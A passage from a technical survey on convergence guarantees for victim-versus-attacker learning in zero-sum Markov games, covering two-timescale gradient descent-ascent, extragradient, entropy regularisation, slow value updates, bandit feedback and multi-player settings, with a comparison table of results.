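The theorem covers games with finitely many states and actions in which every round ends the game with probability at least ζ > 0. The players use direct parameterisation and update simultaneously, estimating gradients with REINFORCE from their own episodes. Each player must also explore by picking an action uniformly at random, instead of sampling from its table, with a small probability (e_x for the victim and e_y for the attacker).

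Exploration limits the noise in REINFORCE's gradient estimates by keeping every action's probability above a minimum. REINFORCE divides by the probability of the chosen action, so an action with a probability of 0.001 contributes a term of size 1,000 when it is chosen. Although the action is rare, the average square of that term is still 1,000, and it grows without limit as the probability shrinks. However, the random actions used for exploration also make each player slightly worse.

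Let ε be the permitted error, and leave out the factors that depend on the game. The exploration rates are then e_x = ε and e_y = ε², and the step sizes, as mentioned earlier, are

η_x = ε^10.5 for the victim and η_y = ε^6 for the attacker.

For ε = 0.1, the attacker's step is about 30,000 times as large as the victim's. After N episodes, where N is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/ζ, C and the numbers of states and actions, the policies x₁, …, x_N satisfy

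expected value of (1/N) Σ Φ(x_i) ≤ v\* + ε.

The theorem bounds the victim's average exploitability over the run. A developer who picks one of the N policies at random gets an expected excess of at most ε. By Markov's inequality, the chance of picking one with an excess above 10ε is at most one in ten. The theorem gives no separate bound for the final policy. In matching pennies, the average could be 0.05 even if the victim spent a tenth of the run, including the last step, at |x| = 0.5.

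Picking the best policy from the run is harder in a game than with a single player, where, as Agarwal and colleagues note, the episodes collected for the gradient also show how good each policy is. In a game, those episodes show only how the victim did against the attacker it faced at the time, so measuring Φ requires training a new attacker against each candidate.

The guarantee covers only the slow player, and the players must agree beforehand which of them will be slow. This matters to Daskalakis and colleagues, who want agents to learn without coordination, but it hardly matters to a developer who runs both programs.

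As a guide to computing cost, the theorem is hopeless. The bound on N is proportional to

C^17.5 / (ε^12.5 · ζ^48.5),

with further factors for the numbers of states and actions. Doubling the mismatch coefficient multiplies the bound by about 185,000. The ratio of 30,000 also leaves out a factor of ζ^−17.5, which is about 3 × 10^17 when games last up to ten rounds on average. What the theorem establishes is that training by policy gradient with a fast attacker reaches any accuracy in polynomial time, which nobody had proved before for independent learners of this kind.

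### How the proof works

The victim should descend Φ, but Φ has kinks wherever several attacks are equally good. In matching pennies, Φ(x) = |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at the best policy. The size of the slope doesn't measure progress, because it stays the same however close the victim gets to the optimum.

The proof therefore tracks a smoothed version of Φ, its Moreau envelope:

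Φ̃(x) = min over x′ of [Φ(x′) + ℓ|x′ − x|²].

Here ℓ bounds how quickly the gradients of f change, as before. The envelope at x is the minimum, over all policies, of exploitability plus a penalty for distance from x. It is smooth because Φ is weakly convex, which means adding (ℓ/2)|x|² makes it convex. In matching pennies ℓ = 1, and the envelope is x² for |x| up to 1/2 and |x| − 1/4 beyond that. Its slope near the optimum is 2x, which shrinks as the victim improves. In general, if the envelope has a small gradient at x, then there is a policy very close to x where Φ is nearly stationary.

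If the attacker played an exact best response every time, this would be the oracle case from the previous section, and the envelope's gradient would fall below ε in about ε^−4 steps. A real attacker falls short of its best response by some amount Δ = Φ(x) − f(x, y). The proof shows that one victim step changes the envelope, on average, by at most

−(η_x/4)|∇Φ̃(x)|² + 2η_x ℓΔ + noise.

The first term is the progress, the second is how much the attacker's shortfall reduces it, and the noise term is proportional to η_x². Summing over a run shows that the average squared gradient is small if the average shortfall is small.

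Lin, Jin and Jordan had earlier bounded the shortfall for losses concave in y. The losses in Markov games are not concave in y, so Daskalakis and colleagues use gradient dominance instead. They smooth the attacker's payoff in the same way and call the size of its gradient Γ. Gradient dominance then implies that Δ is at most a constant times Γ, plus a small exploration term. An attacker far from its best response therefore has a large gradient, and its next step raises its smoothed payoff by an amount proportional to η_y Γ². The victim moves very little, so its step can lower that payoff only by an amount proportional to η_x.

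The smoothed payoff acts as a potential. It lies within fixed limits, so over a long run the attacker's gains can't exceed the victim's reductions by more than a fixed amount. Dropping constants and writing T for the number of steps, this gives

average of Γ² ≤ 1/(T η_y) + η_x/η_y + η_y.

The middle term is 1/ρ, where ρ is the timescale ratio, and the last comes from the noise in the attacker's own steps.

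This argument tracks the attacker's payoff rather than its policy, so it covers matching pennies, where Borkar's theorem does not apply because the best response jumps as x crosses 0. Payoffs change continuously, so a small victim step can't leave the attacker's payoff far below the best available, even when it leaves the attacker's policy far from the best response. For example, when x changes from 0.01 to −0.01, an attacker that keeps its old policy goes from earning 0.01 to earning −0.01, which is only 0.02 less than the new best response earns.

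It remains to show that a small gradient means low exploitability, and here the proof uses the victim's own gradient dominance. Let y be a best response to x, so that f(x, y) = Φ(x). With μ = ζ/C,

|∇ₓf(x, y)| ≥ μ [f(x, y) − min over x′ of f(x′, y)] ≥ μ [Φ(x) − v\*].

The second inequality holds because, against any fixed attacker policy, the victim has a response that keeps its loss at or below v\*. Where Φ is differentiable, its gradient equals ∇ₓf(x, y) by Danskin's theorem, so Φ(x) is close to v\* when this gradient is small. An argument using nearby policies extends this result to points where Φ is not differentiable.

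The exponents in the step sizes follow from these bounds. For the victim's gradient to be of size ε, the average shortfall has to be of order ε², so Γ² has to be of order ε⁴. This requires η_y = ε⁴ and η_x/η_y = ε⁴, so η_x = ε⁸. These step sizes are for the general version of the theorem, which covers any smooth loss with gradient dominance on both sides. Policy gradient adds noise from exploration. The attacker's exploration rate of ε² multiplies the variance of its gradient estimates by up to ε^−2, which lowers η_y to ε⁶. The victim's exploration rate of ε lets noise move it ε^−0.5 times as far per step, so η_x/η_y has to fall from ε⁴ to ε^4.5, which gives η_x = ε^10.5.

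### Whether the speed gap is necessary

Daskalakis and colleagues call the two-timescale rule "necessary" in their abstract. This is right for plain GDA, because no theorem of this kind could hold for equal-speed GDA, which cycles even in matrix games, the simplest Markov games.

Matching pennies also shows that no fixed ratio is enough for every accuracy. When small simultaneous steps settle into a cycle, the victim's policy swings by about 1/√ρ, so an error of ε requires a ratio of order 1/ε². At ε = 0.1 that is about 100, compared with 30,000 in the theorem. Daskalakis and colleagues don't show that their larger ratio is needed in any game.

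Some learning methods can converge without one player learning more slowly than the other. One is optimistic multiplicative weights, which has *last-iterate* results, meaning results about the final policies. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) proves that this method gets within ε of equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, in a class that includes two-player zero-sum Markov games. Daskalakis and colleagues also saw the extragradient method converge in experiments when both players learned at the same speed, though they could not prove that it always does.

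Regularisation may also reduce the need for separation. Kalogiannis and colleagues subtract a small penalty on the attacker's visit frequencies and have the players update in turn. Their theorem still uses separated step sizes. It guarantees that the best pair of policies in the run is an approximate equilibrium after about ε^−6 iterations. Each iteration averages many episodes, so this figure isn't directly comparable with ε^−12.5. In their experiment, however, both players used a step size of 0.1. The game was repeated rock-paper-scissors with a useless fourth action, in which players remember the previous round. From 100 random starts, average exploitability fell to a small positive level set by the penalty. This is one small game, but plain GDA with equal step sizes cycles in its one-round version.

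### Two stronger conditions that fail

Convergence proofs for min-max problems often assume more than gradient dominance. Two popular assumptions would give better guarantees, including convergence of the final policies, but zero-sum Markov games need not satisfy either.

The Minty condition requires a pair (x\*, y\*) such that, at every other pair (x, y),

⟨∇ₓf, x − x\*⟩ − ⟨∇_y f, y − y\*⟩ ≥ 0.

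The left-hand side is the rate at which half the squared distance to (x\*, y\*) falls under continuous equal-speed GDA, as long as neither player is at an edge. The condition therefore means that GDA never moves farther from the equilibrium. In matching pennies it holds with equality, because the pair moves in a circle. Extragradient and similar methods can turn this circle into an inward spiral.

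The ratio game in the table violates the condition. Its only equilibrium is p = q = 0, where both players choose action 2 and the game ends without a payment. At p = q = 1 the derivatives are ∂f/∂p = −10.8 and ∂f/∂q = −3.7, so the left-hand side is −10.8 + 3.7 = −7.1. The victim wins 1 per round there, and its gradient moves it away from the equilibrium about three times as strongly as the attacker's gradient moves the attacker towards it. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that no other pair satisfies the condition either.

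The game is nevertheless easy to solve. Action 2 is better for the attacker whatever the victim does, so the attacker moves towards it and the victim then has to adapt. In the experiments, extragradient reached the equilibrium from p = q = 1. The Minty condition fails because the distance to the equilibrium temporarily increases, but this does not prevent convergence.

This game satisfies the condition near its equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues found another by random search that does not. The victim's payments are −0.6 and −0.3 if it plays action 1 and 0.6 and −0.3 if it plays action 2, and the corresponding stopping probabilities are 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. At equilibrium the victim plays action 1 about 95% of the time and the attacker about 5%. If a and b are small deviations of p and q from these values, the Minty expression is a positive number times

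ab(a − 4b).

The quadratic terms cancel, as they do in matching pennies, and the remainder takes both positive and negative values no matter how close the players are to equilibrium. For example, it is negative whenever a and b are equal and positive. Extragradient still converged in this game, but more slowly and with oscillations.

Researchers have tried to weaken the condition enough to cover such cases. *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization* (2020) shows that a weaker version holds in the first game if 0.3 is changed to 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.49. But its convergence theorem applies only to unconstrained problems, and probabilities are constrained. In *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* (2022), related methods converged well on a hard ratio game even though the estimated violation of the Minty condition was large.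 So the known conditions don't seem to explain why these games are easy for extragradient.

The other assumption is the two-sided Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which applies the PŁ inequality from the previous section to both players. Yang, Kiyavash and He (2020) proved in *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* that alternating GDA then converges to an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks by a fixed factor per step. They also use a larger step size for the attacker, by a factor of order κ², and observed that equal step sizes may fail even when small.

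The PŁ inequality uses the squared gradient to bound how much a player could gain by switching to a best response, while gradient dominance uses the gradient itself. The difference is large near a solution, as matching pennies shows. If the victim plays a fair coin and the attacker's y is 0.01, the victim's gradient is 0.01, and it could gain 0.01 by always playing tails. Half the squared gradient is 0.00005, which must be at least μ times that gain, so the constant μ can be at most 0.005. As y approaches zero, no positive μ works. The penalty of Kalogiannis and colleagues adds curvature, which restores a version of the inequality for the attacker but slightly changes the game.

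### From tables to neural networks

The derivation of gradient dominance relies on the victim being able to choose the best action separately in each state. A policy stored as a table allows this because every state has its own entries. A neural network computes the action probabilities for all states from shared weights, so a change that helps in one state may hurt in another.

Suppose a game starts in one of two states with equal probability, action 1 is right in one state and wrong in the other, and a mistake gives a loss of 1. A tabular policy can learn to avoid every mistake. A network that can't distinguish the states plays action 1 with the same probability in both, so its expected loss is 1/2 whatever that probability is. The gradient contributions from the two states cancel, which leaves the network at a stationary point with a loss of 1/2 even though a loss of 0 is possible. Agarwal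 and colleagues distinguish complete policy classes, which contain every policy, from restricted ones, where training can at most match the best policy in the class.

In a game, restricting the players' policies can also eliminate the equilibrium. Matching pennies has no equilibrium if each player must commit to heads or tails, and a game can lack one for the same reason when the players' networks output a single action rather than probabilities over actions.

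Learning can be slow even when the policy class is complete. A softmax over a table of scores can come arbitrarily close to any policy, but it multiplies each action's gradient by that action's probability, so good actions that have become unlikely recover very slowly. Cen and Chi report single-player problems in which the number of steps softmax policy gradient needs to bring the error down to 0.15 grows at least exponentially with the length of the game, even with exact gradients. This is an exploration problem as well as an optimisation problem, and a penalty on near-zero probabilities makes the number of steps polynomial. In the previous section's game, where the players used sigmoid policies, the victim kept oscillating at every timescale ratio.

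*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) studies whether a loss that is well behaved in the outputs of two competing networks is also well behaved in their weights. This depends on the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If it loses rank, some changes to the outputs become impossible, and the gradient can vanish at a bad policy. A good random starting point does not prevent this, because the Jacobian changes during training.

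Very wide networks avoid the problem because their weights barely have to move. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that alternating GDA on wide enough two-layer networks converges to an approximate equilibrium with high probability from a suitable random start, and that the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The required width grows as the cube of the number of training inputs, divided by the input dimension, so 1,000 inputs of dimension 100 require on the order of ten million hidden units, ignoring constants. Comparable results for training a single network require a width that grows only linearly with the number of inputs.

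Their theorem also assumes a loss that is strongly convex in the victim's outputs and strongly concave in the attacker's, with a bilinear term connecting the two. A matrix game with a suitable penalty has this form, but Markov games in general do not. The ratio game also lacks it, because its loss divides by a stopping probability that the players control.

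## Other ways to reach equilibrium in Markov games

Slowing the victim's learning makes training take longer, and the theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues bounds only the victim's average exploitability over the run. Other methods let both players learn at the same speed. Many of them have a last-iterate guarantee, so a developer can deploy the final victim policy instead of one drawn at random from the run.

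### Looking ahead

Under GDA, each player reacts to the opponent's old position, which the opponent is already leaving. The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, corrects for this with a trial step. Both players take an ordinary GDA step to a trial point, compute their gradients there, and then apply those gradients from where they started. In matching pennies the trial point is (x − ηy, y + ηx), so the full updates are

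x ← x − η(y + ηx) = (1 − η²)x − ηy

y ← y + η(x − ηy) = (1 − η²)y + ηx.

At each step, each player moves towards the fair coin by η² times its distance from it, in addition to its GDA update. This multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 when η is below 1. With η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by 39% in 100 steps, whereas it grew by 64% under simultaneous GDA. A victim that starts 0.4 away from a fair coin, against a fair attacker, is within 0.004 of it after about 930 steps and stays there.

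The extra pull is the same as the damping discussed earlier. An extragradient step on xy is identical to a simultaneous GDA step on xy + (η/2)(x² − y²). Adding a penalty to the loss can move the equilibrium, but extragradient never does. A GDA step from an equilibrium stays there, so the trial point is the equilibrium itself and the full extragradient step stays there too.

Extragradient needs two gradients per step, and the players have to play their trial policies to estimate the second one. The optimistic gradient method needs only one, because it reuses the previous gradient to predict the next:

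x_{t+1} = x_t − η(2y_t − y_{t−1})

y_{t+1} = y_t + η(2x_t − x_{t−1}).

The victim uses 2y_t − y_{t−1} to predict the attacker's next position, assuming the attacker repeats its last move. With η = 0.1, the distance to equilibrium shrinks by about 40% in 100 steps, so the method matches extragradient with half as many gradient evaluations. However, it requires smaller steps than extragradient, and in matching pennies it diverges once η exceeds about 0.58.

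*Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier result that the final policies of the optimistic method approach the set of equilibria at a geometric rate in every matrix game. The rate depends on a constant that measures how quickly the players' incentives to deviate grow as their policies move away from equilibrium. In some matrix games this constant is tiny, so the guaranteed convergence is extremely slow.

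### The extragradient question from 2020

Daskalakis and colleagues saw extragradient converge in experiments that included randomly generated games with several states, but they had no proof even for games with one state. They therefore posed as an open problem whether, if both players use the same constant step size, the final policies of extragradient converge in every ratio game whose stopping probability stays above some positive minimum. If they do, the players could use extragradient without agreeing on who learns more slowly.

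The difficulty was that the Minty condition fails in these games. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller*, found a weaker condition that holds in some of them. Take the earlier ratio game in which only the victim's action affects when the game stops, and let s(p) = 1 − 0.7p be the stopping probability. The payment and the stopping probability are both linear in p, so the victim's part of the Minty expression works out to

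∂f/∂p · (p − p\*) = [s(p\*)/s(p)] · [f(p, q) − f(p\*, q)].

The loss is linear in q, so the attacker's part is f(p, q\*) − f(p, q). If the first factor, s(p\*)/s(p), were 1, the two parts would add up to f(p, q\*) − f(p\*, q), which is never negative because (p\*, q\*) is an equilibrium. But at p = 1 the factor is 3.3, so the victim's part is weighted too heavily. Dividing the victim's part by this factor restores the condition. At p = q = 1, the expression changes from −7.1 to 0.43.

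Anagnostides and colleagues allow this kind of reweighting for each player and require the inequality to hold only on average over a run. They prove that the optimistic gradient method then finds a policy pair within ε of equilibrium in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum Markov games with a single controller, where only one player's actions affect the transitions and the stopping probability.

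This comes close to answering the 2020 question, but it concerns a different method and only a subset of the games. In the ratio game that Daskalakis and colleagues found by random search, both players' actions affect the stopping probability. If a and b are again the players' deviations from equilibrium, the loss in that game near the equilibrium is approximately v\* − 2.3ab. This is matching pennies with a different scale and one coin relabelled, so extragradient with a small step converges from any starting point close enough to the equilibrium. Convergence from far away remains unproved. There, the Minty expression can be negative and the players may move away from the equilibrium for a while.

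Another partial answer uses the weak Minty condition from *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, which allows limited violations of the Minty condition. CEG+, a later variant of extragradient, can handle constrained variables such as probabilities, which the method in that paper cannot. According to *Accelerated Algorithms for Constrained Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization and Comonotone Inclusion* (2022), the error of CEG+ falls in proportion to 1/√T under the weak condition. However, CEG+ takes different steps from plain extragradient, and not every ratio game is known to satisfy the weak condition.

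### Entropy regularisation

Another way to stop the rotation is to change the game slightly by adding an entropy bonus, as in the method of Leslie and Collins. If τ is the temperature and H(x) = −Σ x(a) log x(a) is the entropy of a policy, the loss in a matrix game becomes

f_τ(x, y) = f(x, y) − τH(x) + τH(y).

This function is strongly convex in the victim's probabilities and strongly concave in the attacker's, so it has exactly one equilibrium. Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium, after a 1995 model of players who perceive their payoffs with random errors. In matching pennies, the bonus adds roughly (τ/2)(x² − y²) to the loss near the fair coin, which is the same damping term as before. With τ = η = 0.1, plain GDA on the regularised game spirals inwards near the centre about as fast as extragradient does on the original game.

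The fair coin remains the equilibrium of regularised matching pennies because the game is symmetric, but in most games regularisation moves the equilibrium. If the victim pays 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, then without regularisation both players show heads a third of the time at equilibrium, and the value is 1/3. At τ = 0.1 the victim shows heads 32.3% of the time at the regularised equilibrium, which raises its exploitability by 0.021. At τ = 0.01 the increase is about 0.002.

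Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, combined the bonus with a trial step. The victim's update multiplies probabilities instead of adding to them:

new x(a) ∝ x(a)^(1 − ητ) · exp(−η · loss of action a against the attacker's trial policy).

The power 1 − ητ pulls the probabilities slightly towards each other, and the exponential shifts weight to actions with low losses. The attacker uses the same update with the sign reversed. In matching pennies near the fair coin, the entropy bonus and the trial step both damp the rotation. With η = τ = 0.1, the distance to equilibrium falls to about 22% of its starting value in 100 steps, compared with 61% for extragradient alone.

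Cen and colleagues prove that each iteration multiplies a bound on the players' distance from the regularised equilibrium by 1 − ητ. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For matching pennies at τ = 0.1, the largest step size η their theorem allows is about 0.48, and the bound falls to a hundredth of its initial value in 95 iterations. At τ = 0.01 this takes about 920 iterations. A lower temperature gives a more accurate equilibrium but slower convergence. If τ is proportional to the permitted error ε, the number of iterations is proportional to 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. It depends only logarithmically on the number of actions. The result holds even if the original game has many equilibria.

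A developer who does not want to fix the accuracy in advance can start with a high temperature and lower it during training. If the temperature falls too fast, the regularised equilibrium moves before the players have caught up with it. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives a schedule for matrix games in which players see only noisy payoffs. In round t, the temperature (the entropy weight) is t^(−1/8) and the step size is t^(−5/8). After a million rounds the temperature is still 0.18, which helps explain why the guaranteed error falls only in proportion to t^(−1/8).

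### Slow values

These methods are easiest to analyse when the game has a single payoff table. In a Markov game every state has its own table, as in Shapley's proof, and the entries depend on how the players behave later. The tables therefore change as the players update their policies, so each player has to adapt to changing payoffs as well as a changing opponent.

For example, suppose a pair of actions in state A leads to state B, where the players play matching pennies. If their policies in B circle the fair-coin equilibrium at a distance of 0.4, the expected loss in B swings between −0.08 and 0.08. The corresponding entry in A's table swings with it, which disturbs learning in A even if the players would otherwise have settled there. Over a full cycle, however, the loss in B averages zero, which is the value of matching pennies. If a player used a slow average of past losses in B, its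 table in A would be almost constant.

This is a second meaning of "two timescales". Both players learn at the same speed, but each changes its policy quickly and its estimates of the states' values slowly. In the method of Wei and colleagues, the players take optimistic gradient steps in every state, using a table built from the current value estimates. The estimates then change according to

V_t(s) = (1 − α_t) · V_{t−1}(s) + α_t · (current expected loss in the table of state s).

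The weight α_t shrinks towards zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is 0.175 at step 100 and 0.002 at step 10,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 10, so at step 10,000 no table entry can move by more than about 0.02. Each state is then nearly a fixed matrix game, in which optimistic steps are known to converge.

The values converge because discounting shrinks their errors, as in Shapley's iteration. Shapley's method solves every table completely before it updates the values, whereas Wei and colleagues do both at once. A single round of matching pennies has no later states, so updating the values slowly has no effect, and the optimistic steps alone must damp the rotation.

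Wei and colleagues proved that when the players have exact payoff information, the squared distance between the final policies and the set of equilibria falls in proportion to 1/T after T iterations. They believed this was the first such result for a method in which both players follow the same rule. The constants in the bound are enormous, because its denominator contains the fourth power of the step size, which can be at most 10⁻⁷ for ten states and a discount factor of 0.9. Like the 2020 theorem, this one shows that a method works in principle but can't be used to predict how long training takes.

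A player that uses this method also learns a best response when its opponent never changes, because a fixed opponent is equivalent to one with a single action. The convergence theorem therefore applies to this smaller game, whose equilibrium is the best response. The same program can thus serve as a training partner and, later, as an attacker against a frozen victim.

*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies slow values to Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the long-run payoff of each action. Each player quickly updates its estimates for its own actions and slowly updates its estimate of each state's value. The player then chooses a smoothed best response to the action estimates, as in the method of Leslie and Collins. A player would normally learn slowly about an action it rarely chooses, so it divides the step size by the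 action's probability (up to a limit) to learn about all actions at the same average rate.

Sayin and colleagues describe a method that converges to equilibrium, according to them, but they give no convergence rate. The players see only the state and their own payoffs, and they need not know that they have an opponent. Cai and colleagues object that the proof covers only the value estimates, so the policies the players use might still cycle. This is a serious gap for adversarial training, because a developer deploys the policy and not the value estimate.

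It is also possible to smooth the policies themselves. In the method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, fast parameters w estimate the payoffs of actions, and slow parameters θ determine the policy:

θ ← (1 − β)θ + βw.

Suppose the players in matching pennies turn θ into probabilities with a softmax at temperature τ, and the fast estimates are exact. Near the fair coin, the victim's update is then approximately

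x ← (1 − β)x − (β/τ)y.

The factor 1 − β shrinks x a little at every step, which damps the rotation. At τ = 0.1 the players settle if β is below about 0.02. With a larger β they overshoot and spiral outwards.

Chen and colleagues prove a last-iterate bound for linear function approximation, which replaces tables with estimates that are weighted sums of features of the state and action. The number of samples required is polynomial. This is a step towards the neural networks that developers use in practice, but the theorem does not extend to them because they are not linear in their weights.

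### What the players can observe

The fastest rates assume that the players have a lot of information. For discounted Markov games, the algorithm of Cen and colleagues needs a number of iterations proportional to 1/((1 − γ)³ε), up to logarithmic factors. Their bound has no mismatch coefficient only because the players receive the exact expected payoff of every action in every state, so they never have to find out what happens in a state they rarely visit.

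Under bandit feedback, each player sees the state, its own action and a noisy payoff for that action. In Wei and colleagues' method, the players average out the noise by freezing their policies for a long stretch of play before each update, which requires them to coordinate. Cai and colleagues' method needs no coordination, but its bound on the duality gap (the players' total gain from switching to best responses) falls only in proportion to t^(−1/(9+ν)) after t rounds, where ν can be any positive number.

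*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, October 2026) improved the rate to t^(−1/4). If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10^8 rounds at this rate and more than 10^18 at the earlier one. The bound holds with high probability for the policies in every round simultaneously, and the players do not need to know in advance how long training will last.

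The improvement comes from having Zhang's players keep one value estimate to average out noise and another to define the tables that the policies are learning. The first needs frequent updates, while the second should change slowly. The first is a fast moving average that follows the observed payoffs. The second stays fixed until every state has been visited at least once, and then moves a small, limited distance towards the first. Without this pause, the table of a rarely visited state could change many times between two visits.

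Zhang also replaces entropy with a log barrier, a penalty of −τ Σ log x(a) that grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. In matching pennies, when both players are close to choosing heads half the time, the barrier adds τ(x² − y²) to the loss, which gives twice as much damping as entropy at the same temperature. The barrier also keeps the players exploring every action. The temperature falls more slowly when the value estimates lag behind the observed payoffs.

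The rate cannot be improved much under the same feedback. Zhang cites a 2025 lower bound of order t^(−1/4) for matrix games in which neither player sees the other's actions. Faster rates are possible when the players see each other's actions. In most adversarial training, the developer runs both programs and can record both players' actions, so the problem is easier than it is under bandit feedback.

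The guarantees for bandit feedback from Wei, Cai and Zhang and their colleagues all rely on the strong assumption that the expected time to get from any state to any other is bounded, whatever policies the players use. Board games violate this assumption, because a player can avoid a position forever by never making the moves that lead there. For games without this property, Cai and colleagues prove only a weaker form of convergence, which concerns average play in the states the players visit and assumes that play after the current round is optimal. A victim could satisfy it and still have the kind of weakness attackers look for in a position that training never reached.

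### Hidden information

So far both players have seen the full state. In a partially observed game, such as poker, each player sees only part of it and has to act on the history of its own observations. If the game has a fixed number of rounds and the players forget nothing, min-max still equals max-min. But Shapley's tables can't be used directly, because a player does not know which state it is in.

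A planner can restore them by treating the joint distribution of hidden states and histories as the state. The number of entries in this distribution grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs*, avoid covering all these distributions by improving the policies only where play under the current policies leads. (A POSG is a partially observable stochastic game.) For each player, the algorithm works out what its current policy guarantees against the worst opponent in later rounds. It then solves a one-round game for a better rule π and moves the current policy π̄ part of the way towards it:

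π̄ ← (1 − α)π̄ + απ.

The players then mix in some random actions to keep exploring. In matching pennies the one-round game is the whole game, so π plays heads and tails with equal probability, and each update moves the victim's policy a fraction α of the remaining distance towards π.

On standard test games, this algorithm was competitive with earlier solvers when there were few rounds, and with more rounds it often reached lower exploitability for the same computing time. Its convergence guarantee requires exact solutions of the one-round games, enough coverage of the possible situations and some regularity conditions, and does not specify a convergence rate. The algorithm also plans with a known model of the game, whereas policy gradient methods learn from play.

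### More than two players

Adversarial training may involve several victims, such as a team of robots that one attacker tries to disrupt. Even if the team members share a single loss, the game lacks some of the properties that make the two-player case tractable.

Suppose two teammates each show a coin and an attacker guesses heads or tails. The team wins if both teammates show the same side and the attacker guesses the other. If the teammates see a shared random signal, they can both show heads or both show tails with equal probability and win half the time. Without a signal, they have to randomise independently, and they win at most a quarter of the time against an attacker that knows their policies. But if the attacker commits to a policy first, the team can win at least half the time by showing the side that the attacker guesses less often. Moving second is therefore an advantage when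 there is no shared signal, so min-max does not equal max-min.

A team can also settle on a poor equilibrium. If both teammates must change their behaviour together to improve, neither has a reason to change alone. Gradient dominance still holds for each teammate separately, but it does not rule out such equilibria for the team. Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas analysed these adversarial team Markov games in 2024 as a min-max problem that is nonconvex for the team but has hidden concavity for the attacker, so the attacker's side resembles the two-player case and the team's side is harder to analyse.

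Other games with several players remain tractable because of a property called equilibrium collapse. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over the players' policies from which no player can gain by committing to a fixed policy of its own. Learners with low regret reach such distributions on average. In games with equilibrium collapse, if each player keeps only its own part of the distribution and ignores the correlations, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games have this property, as do some games with more players who interact in pairs and whose payoffs always add up to zero.

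Equilibrium collapse is enough for efficient computation in a one-round game but, as Anagnostides and colleagues stress, not in a Markov game. Their theorem for several players also requires a single controller. Without that assumption, computing a stationary equilibrium can be as hard as the PPAD problems described earlier, even in turn-based games with two players, when the payoffs are not zero-sum.

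A stationary policy has to use the same rule in every round, so a solver has no last round to start from. If a game has a fixed number of rounds and policies may depend on the round, the solver can work backwards from the last round and solve one table at a time. For this reason, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, from September 2026, treats games with pairwise interactions and a fixed number of rounds; the version with infinitely many rounds is PPAD-hard.

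Its method combines optimistic steps, entropy regularization and slowly updated values. Policies change at rate η and values at rate ητ, so at τ = 0.001 the values move a thousand times more slowly. With N players, H rounds and A actions per player, the final policies are within ε of equilibrium after about N²H³ log A/ε iterations, ignoring further logarithmic factors. The players need to know the full model of the game and see each other's policies after every update. In experiments on ten random games with three players, five rounds and two states, a lower temperature gave a smaller final error but took more iterations, as predicted.

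### How the guarantees compare

The table lists each result's assumptions and guarantees. "Bounded travel time" means play reaches every state from every other within a bounded expected time, under any policies. Iterations and rounds are not comparable, because one iteration may use exact payoffs or many rounds of play. The rates omit logarithmic factors and most constants.

| Result | Main assumptions | Same rule for both players? | What the guarantee covers | What each player observes | Rate |
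|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues | Zero-sum; finite mismatch coefficient | No, the victim is slower | Victim's average over the run | States, own actions and payoffs | Error ε in about ε^−12.5 episodes |
| Cen and colleagues | Zero-sum; discounted | Yes | Final policies | Exact payoff of each own action in every state | Error ε in about 1/ε iterations |
| Wei and colleagues | Zero-sum; bounded travel time when learning from play | Yes | Final policies | States, own actions and payoffs, in long coordinated batches | Gap t^(−1/8) after t rounds |
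| Sayin and colleagues | Zero-sum; restrictions on the transitions | Yes | Value estimates | States, own actions and payoffs | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Zero-sum; linear function approximation | Yes | Final policies | States, own actions and payoffs | Polynomial number of samples |
| Cai and colleagues | Zero-sum; bounded travel time | Yes | Policies in every round | States, own actions and payoffs | Gap t^(−1/(9+ν)) after t rounds |
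| Zhang | Zero-sum; bounded travel time | Yes | Policies in every round | States, own actions and payoffs | Gap t^(−1/4) after t rounds |
| Anagnostides and colleagues | Two or more players; single controller; equilibrium collapse | Yes | One set of policies from the run | Exact gradient of own payoff | Error ε in about 1/ε² iterations |
| Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) | Zero-sum convex Markov games | No, players alternate with different step sizes | Best pair of policies in the run | Own sampled episodes | Error ε in about ε^−6 iterations |
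| *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* | Pairwise interactions; payoffs sum to zero; fixed number of rounds | Yes | Final policies | Full model and all policies | Error ε in about 1/ε iterations |
| Escudie and colleagues | Zero-sum; hidden states; fixed number of rounds; exact one-round solutions | Yes | Averaged policies, under further conditions | Full model during planning; own and public observations during play | None |

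## How robust the trained victim is

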